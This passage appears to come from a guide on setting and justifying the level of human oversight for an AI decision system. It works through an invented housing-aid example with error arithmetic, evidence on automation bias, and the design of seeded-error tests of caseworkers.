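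Banks have long documented their models and had someone independent challenge them. US regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, but the new version reportedly leaves out generative and agentic AI. A bank can still use the guidance's methods for a credit-scoring model, but for an agent that moves money it would need another source, such as the framework the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gave its examiners in November.

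| Instrument | Who must write | What must be written | Binding? | In force when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Algorithmic Impact Assessment, with published results | Yes, for federal departments | Since April 2019, later revised |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Deployers of remote biometric identification | No specific document, but proof of two separate verifications is advisable | Yes, with exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
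| AI Act, Article 14(3) and Annex IV, point 2(e) | Providers of high-risk systems | Assessment of the oversight measures needed | Yes | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 18 | The same providers | Nothing new; they keep the documentation for ten years | Yes | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | No justification; they assign competent overseers and keep logs for at least six months | Yes | Same dates; 2 August 2030 at the latest for systems meant for public authorities |
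| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Fundamental rights impact assessment, including how they implement oversight | Yes | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 at the latest for older systems meant for public authorities |
| AESIA's guide, items 29 to 32 | Deployers (29, 30) and providers (31, 32) | Explanation of the level, procedure for it, manuals on its mechanisms and on interruption | No | Revised 10 December 2025 |
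| EN 18286:2026 | Providers that adopt it | Quality management system documents | No, but gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 | Since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Mainly providers | Selection and documentation of oversight measures, going by the headings | No, a draft | Enquiry closed 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Nobody; it offers guidance | Nothing mandatory | No | Draft of November 2025; final publication unconfirmed |
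| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability | No, unless a contract requires it | Since December 2023 |
| NIST framework, Map 3.5 | Organisations that adopt it | Their oversight processes, defined and assessed | No | Since January 2023 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Impact assessment for high-impact AI, and any waivers | Yes, for agencies | Issued April 2025; practices due by April 2026 |
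| California's privacy regulations | Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions | Risk assessment and notices; evidence of human involvement if they claim to fall outside | Yes | 1 January 2026; duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Banks | Model documentation; reportedly nothing on generative or agentic AI | No, supervisory guidance | Since April 2026 |

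## Deriving the level from the risk

No law sets the oversight level for the housing office's refusals, so the office has to work it out from the harm a wrong refusal can do. It first lists the ways the system could hurt someone and rates each one. It then checks whether a person could step in before the harm occurs, estimates how many errors that person would miss, and compares the level it favours with the next lighter and next heavier ones. Finally, someone with enough authority accepts the risk that remains.

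The office has to do this separately for each system. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends this even for technically similar systems, because their autonomy and potential impact may differ in use.

### Harms, and whether the office can undo them

"The system may be inaccurate" is too vague to help anyone choose a level. A harm scenario should run from the fault to the person it hurts. For example, the system mistakes a seasonal worker's best month for her usual income and proposes a refusal, a caseworker agrees, and the landlord lets the flat to someone else. From this scenario, the office can see that a caseworker has to look for income that varies by month, and has to find it before the flat is let.

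The list should also include harms the oversight itself causes. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. A long review queue also keeps every family waiting.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written mainly for providers, treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. To judge severity, the office can borrow from IOSCO's toolkit for financial supervisors, which, according to Mondaq, considers how many clients an incident might affect, what type of clients they are, and whether they have effective means of redress. The same refusal would do far more harm to a family facing eviction than to one with savings, so the office should rate the two cases separately.

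Reversing a refusal also may not undo its effects. A caseworker can cancel the refusal letter in a minute, but she can't get back a flat that the landlord has already let to someone else. An appeal helps only families who lodge one and can hold out until the office decides it.

### Time to harm and time to act

For each scenario, the office estimates the time between the system's output and the harm. It compares this with the time a person needs to notice the error, understand it and act. If the person needs longer, she can't prevent the harm, whatever powers the policy gives her.

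The time a person needs to start paying attention is easy to leave out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. She had the power to intervene, but investigators found that distraction had impaired her ability to act in time.

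The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes measuring operators' average reaction time. However, if harm occurs after exactly the average time operators take to intervene, a large share of interventions will come too late. It would be safer to use a slower reaction time, such as the time within which 95 per cent of interventions occur.

In the housing office, the oversight level determines how much time there is to review a letter before it goes out. Suppose the system proposes 10,000 refusals over 250 working days, and each takes 12 minutes to review. That is 40 refusals and eight hours of review a day. Under a one-day veto, a single caseworker could keep up only if she took no breaks. When 80 refusals arrive after a public holiday, she reads 40 and the other 40 go out unread. If the letters needed her approval instead, 40 families would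 wait another day. On quiet days the two levels could stop the same errors, so the choice depends mostly on the busy days.

Once a letter has gone out, the deadline for correcting an error depends on the family's situation. If a landlord will hold a flat for 14 days, a weekly review may find the error in time for the office to pay, but a monthly review often won't.

### When nobody can act in time

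Suppose the city later lets the software block a payment as soon as it detects possible fraud, and the block takes effect within a second. No caseworker can prevent a wrong block. The record should include this fact and both times, and should avoid the term human-on-the-loop if readers might take it to mean that a caseworker can veto the block.

It should then explain what limits the harm instead. The office could forbid the software to block rent payments, cap the amount it can block, or have each block lapse after a day unless a caseworker confirms it. The last option is useful because a family gets its money if the caseworker does nothing. Gaube and colleagues suggest that systems too complex for real-time oversight may need guardrails of this sort before anyone deploys them. (Levels for different types of agent action come later.)

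A review afterwards needs a deadline before the harm becomes permanent, and it can't prevent immediate harm. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest and search. An officer may later assess the case and release the suspect, but the suspect has still been arrested. If neither technical limits nor later review can reduce such a harm to an acceptable level, the record should state that the system may not take that action.

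### The housing case in numbers

All the figures for the housing office are invented. The system proposes 10,000 refusals a year, and 600 of them (6 per cent) are wrong. A review takes 12 minutes. Caseworkers catch 70 per cent of the wrong refusals (the detection rate) and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the correct ones. The detection rate is an assumption until the office tests its caseworkers.

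| Arrangement | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong refusals not caught | Correct refusals overturned | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Review of a 10% sample afterwards | 42, after the letter | 558 | 19 | 200 |
| One review of every refusal beforehand | 420 | 180 | 188 | 2,000 |
| Two independent reviews beforehand | 546 | 54 | 372 | 4,000 |

These are the results before any appeals. A random sample of 1,000 refusals contains about 60 wrong ones, and caseworkers find 42 of them. All 600 families still receive a wrong letter, so the sample protects them poorly, although it helps the office estimate how often the system goes wrong. EDPS also gives 10 per cent as an example of how much of the decision log to audit, and wants samples to include different types of outcome. An office that samples only refusals won't find out how often the system wrongly grants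 aid.

If caseworkers review every refusal once, they stop 420 of the 600 wrong refusals (70 per cent) and miss 180. They also overturn 188 of the 9,400 correct refusals (2 per cent). The reviews take 2,000 hours, or about 4.8 hours for each wrong refusal stopped.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) provides a general rule for when a review is worth its cost. Let *q* be the probability that an output is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the output without review has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*. Reviewing it has an expected loss of *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore better when

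*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

For the housing office, *q* is 0.94. If only wrong refusals count as errors, *r* is 180 out of 10,000, or 0.018. The rule then favours review if a wrong refusal is worse than losing the caseworker time needed for about 24 reviews, which is again 4.8 hours, and a family losing its home is clearly worse than that.

The result depends on what the office counts as an error. If it considers a wrong payment as bad as a wrong refusal, one review reduces total errors from 600 to 368, and avoiding each error takes about 8.6 hours. Most people would probably consider a wrong refusal worse, but the office should say so in the record, because otherwise it has given the 188 wrong payments no weight.

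### If caseworkers catch only 40 per cent

At a detection rate of 40 per cent, one review stops 240 wrong refusals and leaves 360. It still takes 2,000 hours, and caseworkers still overturn 188 correct refusals. That leaves 548 errors in total, only slightly fewer than the 600 without review. If detection fell below about 31 per cent, the caseworkers would make more errors than they corrected.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of an environmental AI system, illustrates how a weak reviewer can make results worse. The system's decisions were 92.7 per cent accurate without review. In a simulation with a reviewer who was right on 70 per cent of the cases the system passed on, overall accuracy fell to 84.2 per cent, even with the policy adjusted for the reviewer's weakness. That figure measures the reviewer's accuracy on all the cases passed on, whereas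 the housing office's 70 per cent is the share of wrong refusals its caseworkers catch. The caseworkers make the right call on about 96 per cent of all files.

Detection could easily fall if the workload grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) starts from the constraint that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If proposed refusals rise to 15,000 and the office still has 2,000 hours, caseworkers must either cut each review to eight minutes or leave a third of the files unread. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

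The office might not notice the decline. As detection falls from 70 to 40 per cent, the number of wrong refusals that caseworkers correct falls from 420 to 240. A manager who sees only the corrections could conclude that the system has improved.

At a catch rate of 40 per cent, the office can no longer justify a single approval step with the figures it used at 70 per cent. Adding a second reviewer would double the hours it pays for, and even if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, 216 wrong refusals would get through, more than the 180 that a single reviewer misses at 70 per cent. The office would do better to find out why caseworkers miss so much. If they work from the system's summary, it could give them the full file. Otherwise, it could have caseworkers decide the hardest cases themselves, or delay the launch.

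### The next heavier level

With the detection rate back at 70 per cent, a second review appears to cut the remaining wrong refusals from 180 to 54. Stopping those 126 takes another 2,000 hours, or almost 16 hours each. The office could still decide that keeping families in their homes is worth the extra time.

But the 54 comes from multiplying 30 per cent by 30 per cent, which only works if the two caseworkers' mistakes are independent. Engineers who study human reliability don't assume this. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes an established method with five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next, from zero to complete. With complete dependence, the second caseworker misses everything the first one missed, and 180 wrong refusals remain. Two caseworkers who read the same faulty summary may come close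 to complete dependence.

Hospitals often have two nurses check high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, a reduction of 29 per cent. The same reduction in the housing office would leave 128 wrong refusals rather than 54. Giving medicines and refusing housing aid are very different tasks, so this is only a rough guide. The evidence is thin even in hospitals. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence of lower error rates overall.

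A second nurse's signature doesn't prove she made her own check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes practices that range from independent verification to confirming a colleague's conclusion. If the housing office wants two reviews, it should at least hide the first caseworker's decision from the second.

It also has to decide what happens when the two caseworkers disagree. The figures in the table are for a rule that lets either caseworker overturn a refusal. If both have to agree to overturn it, they stop only 294 wrong refusals and leave 306, which is worse than a single review. But letting either one overturn it raises the number of wrongly overturned refusals from 188 to about 372. EDPS recommends independent checks by more than one person for high-stakes decisions, with a documented way to resolve disagreements.

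The other heavier option is human-in-control, where caseworkers write each decision themselves. If that took 15 minutes a file, the office would spend 2,500 hours a year rather than 2,000. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that review is worthwhile when checking takes much less effort than producing the output, as when software extracts fields from a form, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. The housing office is close to the second case, since checking a file takes 12 minutes and deciding it would take 15. Using the system would save only 500 hours a year, and the office should ask whether that is worth the risk that caseworkers agree too readily with the system's output.

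### The case for lighter oversight

An office that always chooses the heavier level will spend a lot of money on checks that do little. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* found that review could cost more than the errors it prevented when missed errors cost little, but that review was 78.4 per cent cheaper than full automation when the cost per miss was high. In the housing office, a mistake in a reminder about a missing document does little harm, so reviewing every reminder would be wasteful.

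Review also delays answers. Most of the proposed refusals are correct, and a family that can't get aid from the office may want to know quickly so it can look elsewhere. A wrongly refused family can't appeal until it has a decision, although it would rather wait a few days for the right one.

Full review also takes 2,000 hours from the caseworkers who handle difficult applications, and 94 per cent of the files they review contain no wrong refusal. Suppose 2,500 of the refusals involve irregular income, and these contain 400 of the 600 errors. If caseworkers reviewed only these files, they would stop 280 wrong refusals in 500 hours, which is two thirds of the benefit of full review in a quarter of the time. They could also spend longer on each file, which might raise the detection rate.

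In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated targeted review for the American food aid programme, where states lack the staff to check every detail of every case. One approach used risk scores from a statistical model to pick cases for reviewers to search. Another added AI flags that pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies. Under the main assumptions, review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that used both.

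The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check one part of a case and has a 50 per cent chance of correcting its errors, but needs 5 minutes to check an AI flag and corrects 80 per cent of the real errors flagged. The conclusion held under a wide range of alternative assumptions, but it comes from a simulation of a flagging tool, not a trial. The data also come from households that received benefits, so the study can't show how well targeting finds people whom an office wrongly refused.

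Targeting also leaves some families without protection. In the example above, nobody opens the files of 200 families who were wrongly refused. EDPS warns that such systems often can't reliably detect when a case is beyond their abilities, so the office can't rely on the system to hand over every difficult case. The office could reduce the danger by also checking a random sample of the remaining files, but a later check may come too late for those 200 families.

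The argument for lighter review of refusals is therefore weaker than the savings make it seem. The office has 2,000 hours, a wrong refusal can make a family lose its home, and nobody has shown that the other 7,500 files are safe to ignore. If the office later finds that errors cluster in a few types of case, it will have good reason to reconsider.

### Why human review can't replace a safer system

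According to EDPS, an organisation should not rely on adding a reviewer to make up for a poor system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into use. EDPS gives no figure for "frequent", so the organisation has to set its own limit on the system's error rate, measured before human review.

The arithmetic supports fixing the system first. If the provider halves the error rate to 3 per cent, there are 300 wrong refusals before review, and one review that catches 70 per cent of them leaves 90. Even if the review catches only 40 per cent, 180 remain, the same number as with the original system and 70 per cent detection. The improvement also protects families on days when the caseworkers are tired or busy.

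Reviewers can only catch errors they can recognise. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, according to the EDPS, and its providers relied on doctors to notice. Many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge its recommendations.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows what can happen when an organisation doesn't want its reviewers to intervene. The scheme compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often produced debt notices without adequate oversight. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, so a record that "a human reviews each notice" would have been formally correct. But EDPS reports that many staff processed the notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

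For this reason, the housing office should describe the system's errors and what the provider has done to reduce them before it describes the review. For example, the record should explain why the system misreads seasonal income, not just state that a caseworker will check.

### Harms that don't fit in the count

The 180 remaining wrong refusals may not be spread evenly across families. Suppose single parents account for 2,000 of the 10,000 proposed refusals but for 90 of the 180 errors that get through. The office would then wrongly refuse 4.5 per cent of them, against 1.1 per cent of everyone else in the pool. Neither the total nor a calculation of hours per error would reveal this difference.

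Human review may not correct this. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations either from an AI system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency for people to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A housing office that needs to cut spending could put similar pressure on its caseworkers.

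Comparing error rates across groups is a task for systemic oversight, whatever level the office chooses for single decisions. The office could set a separate limit, for example that no group's rate of wrong refusals may exceed 1.5 times that of the others. Small groups make such comparisons unreliable, and the office may not hold the data it needs, in which case the office should state in the record that it can't rule out unequal treatment.

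Some harms are even harder to measure, such as the humiliation of having to prove one's poverty twice, or a family's decision never to apply again after a wrong refusal. Inventing a price for them would make the calculation look more complete than it is. The office can instead describe these harms and explain how they affected its choice. For example, it might prefer approval in advance because of them, even if later correction would cost less.

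### Accepting what remains

With these assumptions, the office can defend one review of every refusal before the letter goes out. Checking a sample afterwards would let all 600 wrong letters reach families. With a veto, refusals would go out unread whenever caseworkers fell behind, and the office would save little work if they did read every file. A second review might leave only 54 wrong refusals, but it would double the hours, and the office has no evidence yet that its caseworkers would make independent mistakes. Having caseworkers write every decision is the closest alternative, and the office should test whether it would prevent enough errors to justify the extra 500 hours.

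The residual risk is 180 wrong refusals a year, or three to four a week, plus 188 wrong payments. The record should include these as numbers of families and payments, because "low residual risk" would hide them. It should also show that wrong refusals double if detection is only 40 per cent.

CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to set objective criteria for the risk they will accept, but doesn't specify the acceptable level. The housing office can set its own criteria in the same way. It should choose its limit before it calculates the result, since a limit of 200 wrong refusals looks suspicious if the office adopted it after calculating 180.

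The person who accepts the risk should be able to change it. A caseworker can't hire more reviewers or withdraw the system, so her signature would only shift the blame to her. The head of the housing office could do both. She should sign a statement that she accepts about 180 wrong refusals a year at 70 per cent detection, and that the office will not use the system on these terms if tests show 40 per cent detection.

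## Gathering evidence that the overseers can do the job

The head of the housing office will accept about 180 wrong refusals a year because she expects her caseworkers to catch 70 per cent of the 600 that the system proposes. Nobody has measured that rate yet. If the caseworkers caught none, the office would spend 2,000 hours a year on reviews and still send out all 600 wrong refusals. Each percentage point increase in the detection rate would spare six more families a year from a wrong refusal.

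### Five kinds of evidence

Most offices already have some evidence about their overseers, but the evidence that is easiest to gather tends to be the weakest. An office could use, in rough order from weakest to strongest, training certificates, reviewers' opinions, overturn statistics, seeded-error tests and controlled comparisons.

A training certificate shows only that a caseworker took a course. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether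 the training helped, but it didn't fully protect them from the errors.

Reviewers' opinions are useful on some questions, such as whether caseworkers have time to open the file or get into trouble for overturning a refusal. They are much less useful on how many errors caseworkers miss, since nobody tells them about the misses. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independent evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they couldn't notice how often the model was wrong.

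Overturn statistics at least measure what reviewers do, but they count good and bad overturns together. Under the housing office's assumptions, caseworkers overturn 420 wrong refusals and 188 correct ones, an overturn rate of 6.1 per cent. Caseworkers who overturned only 240 wrong refusals and 368 correct ones would have the same rate.

A seeded-error test measures the detection rate directly, because the office knows in advance which outputs are wrong. But it can't show whether the system made the caseworkers worse at finding errors. To find that out, the office needs a controlled comparison, where people review similar cases with and without the system, or with different versions of the screen.

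In one such comparison, which Sánchez also reports, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They also looked at these cases less closely with the AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. A seeded-error test alone would have produced only the 39 per cent figure, and a manager might have concluded that the readers were bad at their job.

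Controlled comparisons need large samples, though. Each group would need to review nearly 300 wrong outputs for the comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 70 per cent from one of 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The housing office would need a comparison to find out whether caseworkers who write every decision themselves make fewer mistakes than those who approve proposals. It may have to settle for a small trial, or persuade the provider and some other cities to share a larger one. A seeded-error test is the best evidence of its detection rate that the office can realistically get.

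### How people respond to wrong suggestions

A well-known study of automation bias is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

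| Radiologists | Number in group | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. They still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

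An office shouldn't copy these percentages into its own record. Sánchez points out that no real AI system produced the suggestions, that 30 per cent of them were wrong, far more than in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. It isn't obvious how these differences affect the result. The radiologists may have tried less hard without a patient, but people have even more reason to trust a system that is wrong only 6 per cent of the time.

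*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans and found a stronger effect of experience. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers. With only 30 ratings in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are safe from automation bias, especially given the mammogram results.

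People can also trust a system too little, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found in its experiment with hiring and lending professionals. The EDPS cites this experiment's finding that the professionals did not prefer fair recommendations. The full paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game about repaying money, and trained models to predict how well each person would do. They then asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some chose alone, some saw recommendations from a "fair" model, and others saw them from a "generic" model that also used gender and nationality. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen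 applicant had done.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. But they chose the applicant it preferred only about 55 per cent of the time, even when its grades for the two were two points apart, and they earned no more than people without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The generic model, which favoured men and Germans, still pushed participants' choices in that direction, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A manager who counted only how often they disagreed with the system would have wrongly concluded that they were judging independently.

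### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green uses results like these to argue that such policies assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, when the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. Green adds that the policies also do harm, because a government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that its oversight works before it adopts the system.

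One reply is that bad oversight often reflects bad working conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) treats effectiveness as a matter of designing the technology, choosing and training the people, and arranging their work. This reply is fair for a caseworker with several hundred files to clear by the evening, but less convincing for the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who had the relevant expertise, the images and the freedom to give any rating.

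A better reply is that people and AI do well together on some tasks. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. By contrast, when 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

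Sánchez suggests that the difference may depend on how hard the output is to check. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, it is bad news for the housing office, where checking a refusal takes almost as long as deciding the case from scratch.

Oversight may also have purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, argues that oversight puts an accountable person in charge of a system that can't itself be liable, and that it attempts to bring empathy into the decision. These are good reasons to involve a caseworker, but they don't support a claim that she will stop 420 wrong refusals.

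Green seems right that an office should have to show that its overseers can do the job before it launches a system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) are more hopeful about oversight, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* cites him when describing tests of whether overseers detect and correct errors. A housing office that runs such a test before launch does roughly what he asks. If it can't run one, it should assume a low detection rate.

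### Sensitivity and bias

An office that finds a low detection rate also needs to know why it is low. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise.

Imagine that each file arouses some amount of suspicion in a caseworker. Wrong refusals arouse more suspicion than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong refusals look ordinary and some correct ones look odd. She objects when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, or how far apart the two groups are. Bias is her readiness to object, or where she sets the threshold. (This use of "bias" has nothing to do with prejudice.)

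Let *H* be the share of wrong refusals she overturns, which is the detection rate, and *F* the share of correct refusals she overturns. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and threshold *k* = −*z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the housing office, *H* is 0.70 and *F* is 0.02, so *d′* = 0.524 − (−2.054) = 2.58 and *k* = 2.05. The table compares these caseworkers with three other groups.

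| Caseworkers | Sensitivity | Threshold | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the office assumes | 2.58 | 2.05 | 70% | 2% |
| Equally able, readier to object | 2.58 | 1.28 | 90% | 10% |
| Equally able, more reluctant | 2.58 | 2.83 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Less able, same threshold | 1.80 | 2.05 | 40% | 2% |

If the office only urged its caseworkers to be more sceptical, they might move to the second row. They would miss about 60 wrong refusals instead of 180, but also overturn 940 correct ones instead of 188. Warnings about automation bias may also make people object more often without making them better at knowing when they should.

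The bottom two rows have the same detection rate but need different remedies. Reluctant caseworkers can recognise the errors but don't act on them, perhaps because their manager dislikes delays, so the office should change the incentives. Less able caseworkers need a fuller file, better training or more time. The two groups differ only in how many correct refusals they overturn, so a test has to include plenty of correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

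In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability probably changes the threshold most, while an accurate confidence score could improve sensitivity. Explanations are riskier. Sánchez warns that a persuasive one may increase trust without helping anyone recognise a wrong answer. The office can check whether a new feature helps by testing its caseworkers with and without it.

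### Running a seeded-error test

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how people respond. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. In AESIA's example, a family aid system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount.

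The housing office could run its test like this:

1. It decides how many errors caseworkers have to catch, and writes the number down before anyone sees a result.
2. It collects 50 wrong refusals that resemble the system's real mistakes, using past appeals and trial runs. If two thirds of the real errors involve irregular income, about 33 of the 50 should too. Crude errors, such as an income with an extra zero, would make the caseworkers look better than they are.
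3. It mixes these with 783 correct refusals, so that 6 per cent of the files are wrong, as in normal work. Experienced staff first have to confirm that the 783 really are correct, because an unchecked batch would contain errors of its own.
4. It loads everything into a copy of the live system, with the same screen, the same documents and the usual number of files per day.
5. It starts with a run of correct proposals, as in the mammogram experiment, so that caseworkers settle into their normal level of trust. It then scatters the errors across the whole test, including late afternoons.
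6. It counts an error as caught only if the caseworker rejects the refusal for the right reason. It also counts how many correct refusals she overturns.
7. It goes through the misses with the caseworkers.

For the last step, Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether the overseer had the right information, noticed it, and interpreted it correctly. A caseworker who never saw the payslips needs a different screen, while one who saw them but mistook a seasonal bonus for regular pay needs training.

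Reviewing the test's 833 files at 12 minutes each takes about 167 hours, and confirming the correct ones takes almost as long again. Making 30 per cent of the files wrong would reduce the caseworkers' part to 33 hours, but they would soon notice that about every third file had a mistake and start looking for mistakes in a way they never would at work.

The method also needs an agreed right answer for every file. Agreeing on one is manageable for a misread payslip but much harder for an unfair refusal, because fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, as Langer, Lazar and Baum point out.

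### Why the errors stay out of live work

AESIA wants the forced error mode to work only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error. If caseworkers catch 70 per cent of 50 seeded refusals, they approve the other 15. In a live system using real applications, 15 families would then receive letters refusing them aid because of a staff test. The office could program the software to intercept those letters, but the families would be protected only if the interception worked every time.

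The drawback is that people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. The measured rate is therefore probably higher than the rate in everyday work, by an amount the test can't show.

The office can narrow the gap a little. AESIA allows the mode to be used at any time in an environment whose data and cases match the live system, so testing can continue after launch. The office could tell caseworkers that they will spend a few shifts each year in that environment, without saying which. It should get their agreement first, since staff who feel tricked may stop reporting their own mistakes.

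The office can also compare the test with live work by having a senior caseworker re-examine a random sample of 500 approved refusals, using the full files. She should find about 10 wrong refusals if caseworkers catch 70 per cent of errors, and about 19 if they catch only 40 per cent. Finding 19 would strongly suggest that the test overstated how many errors caseworkers catch. The refusal letters will already have gone out, so the office has to correct any errors she finds quickly.

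### What 35 out of 50 proves

Suppose the caseworkers catch 35 of the 50 seeded errors. That is exactly the 70 per cent the office assumed, and it would be tempting to stop there. But another 50 errors of the same kind might have produced 31 or 39. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives its two ends as

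[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent.

About 264 wrong refusals a year would get past the caseworkers if they catch 56 per cent, and about 114 if they catch 81 per cent. The head of the office thought she was accepting 180, and she should know that the test result is consistent with 84 more. She had said she would not use the system on these terms if the caseworkers caught only 40 per cent. The result makes a rate that low look very unlikely, at least under test conditions.

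Whether catching 35 of the 50 errors is a pass depends on the rule the office wrote down beforehand. Suppose the office allows at most 200 wrong refusals to remain, which requires caseworkers to catch two thirds of the errors. The measured 70 per cent meets that requirement, but the lower end of the interval is well below it. Caseworkers would have to catch 40 of the 50 for the whole interval to meet it. A rule that requires this seems right when families might lose their homes, though it will sometimes fail a team that is good enough.

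More seeded errors would narrow the range. If caseworkers caught 140 of 200, the interval would run from 63 to 76 per cent, which would leave between 144 and 222 wrong refusals uncaught. At the normal error rate, that test would need more than 3,300 files and about 667 hours, a third of the office's annual review time.

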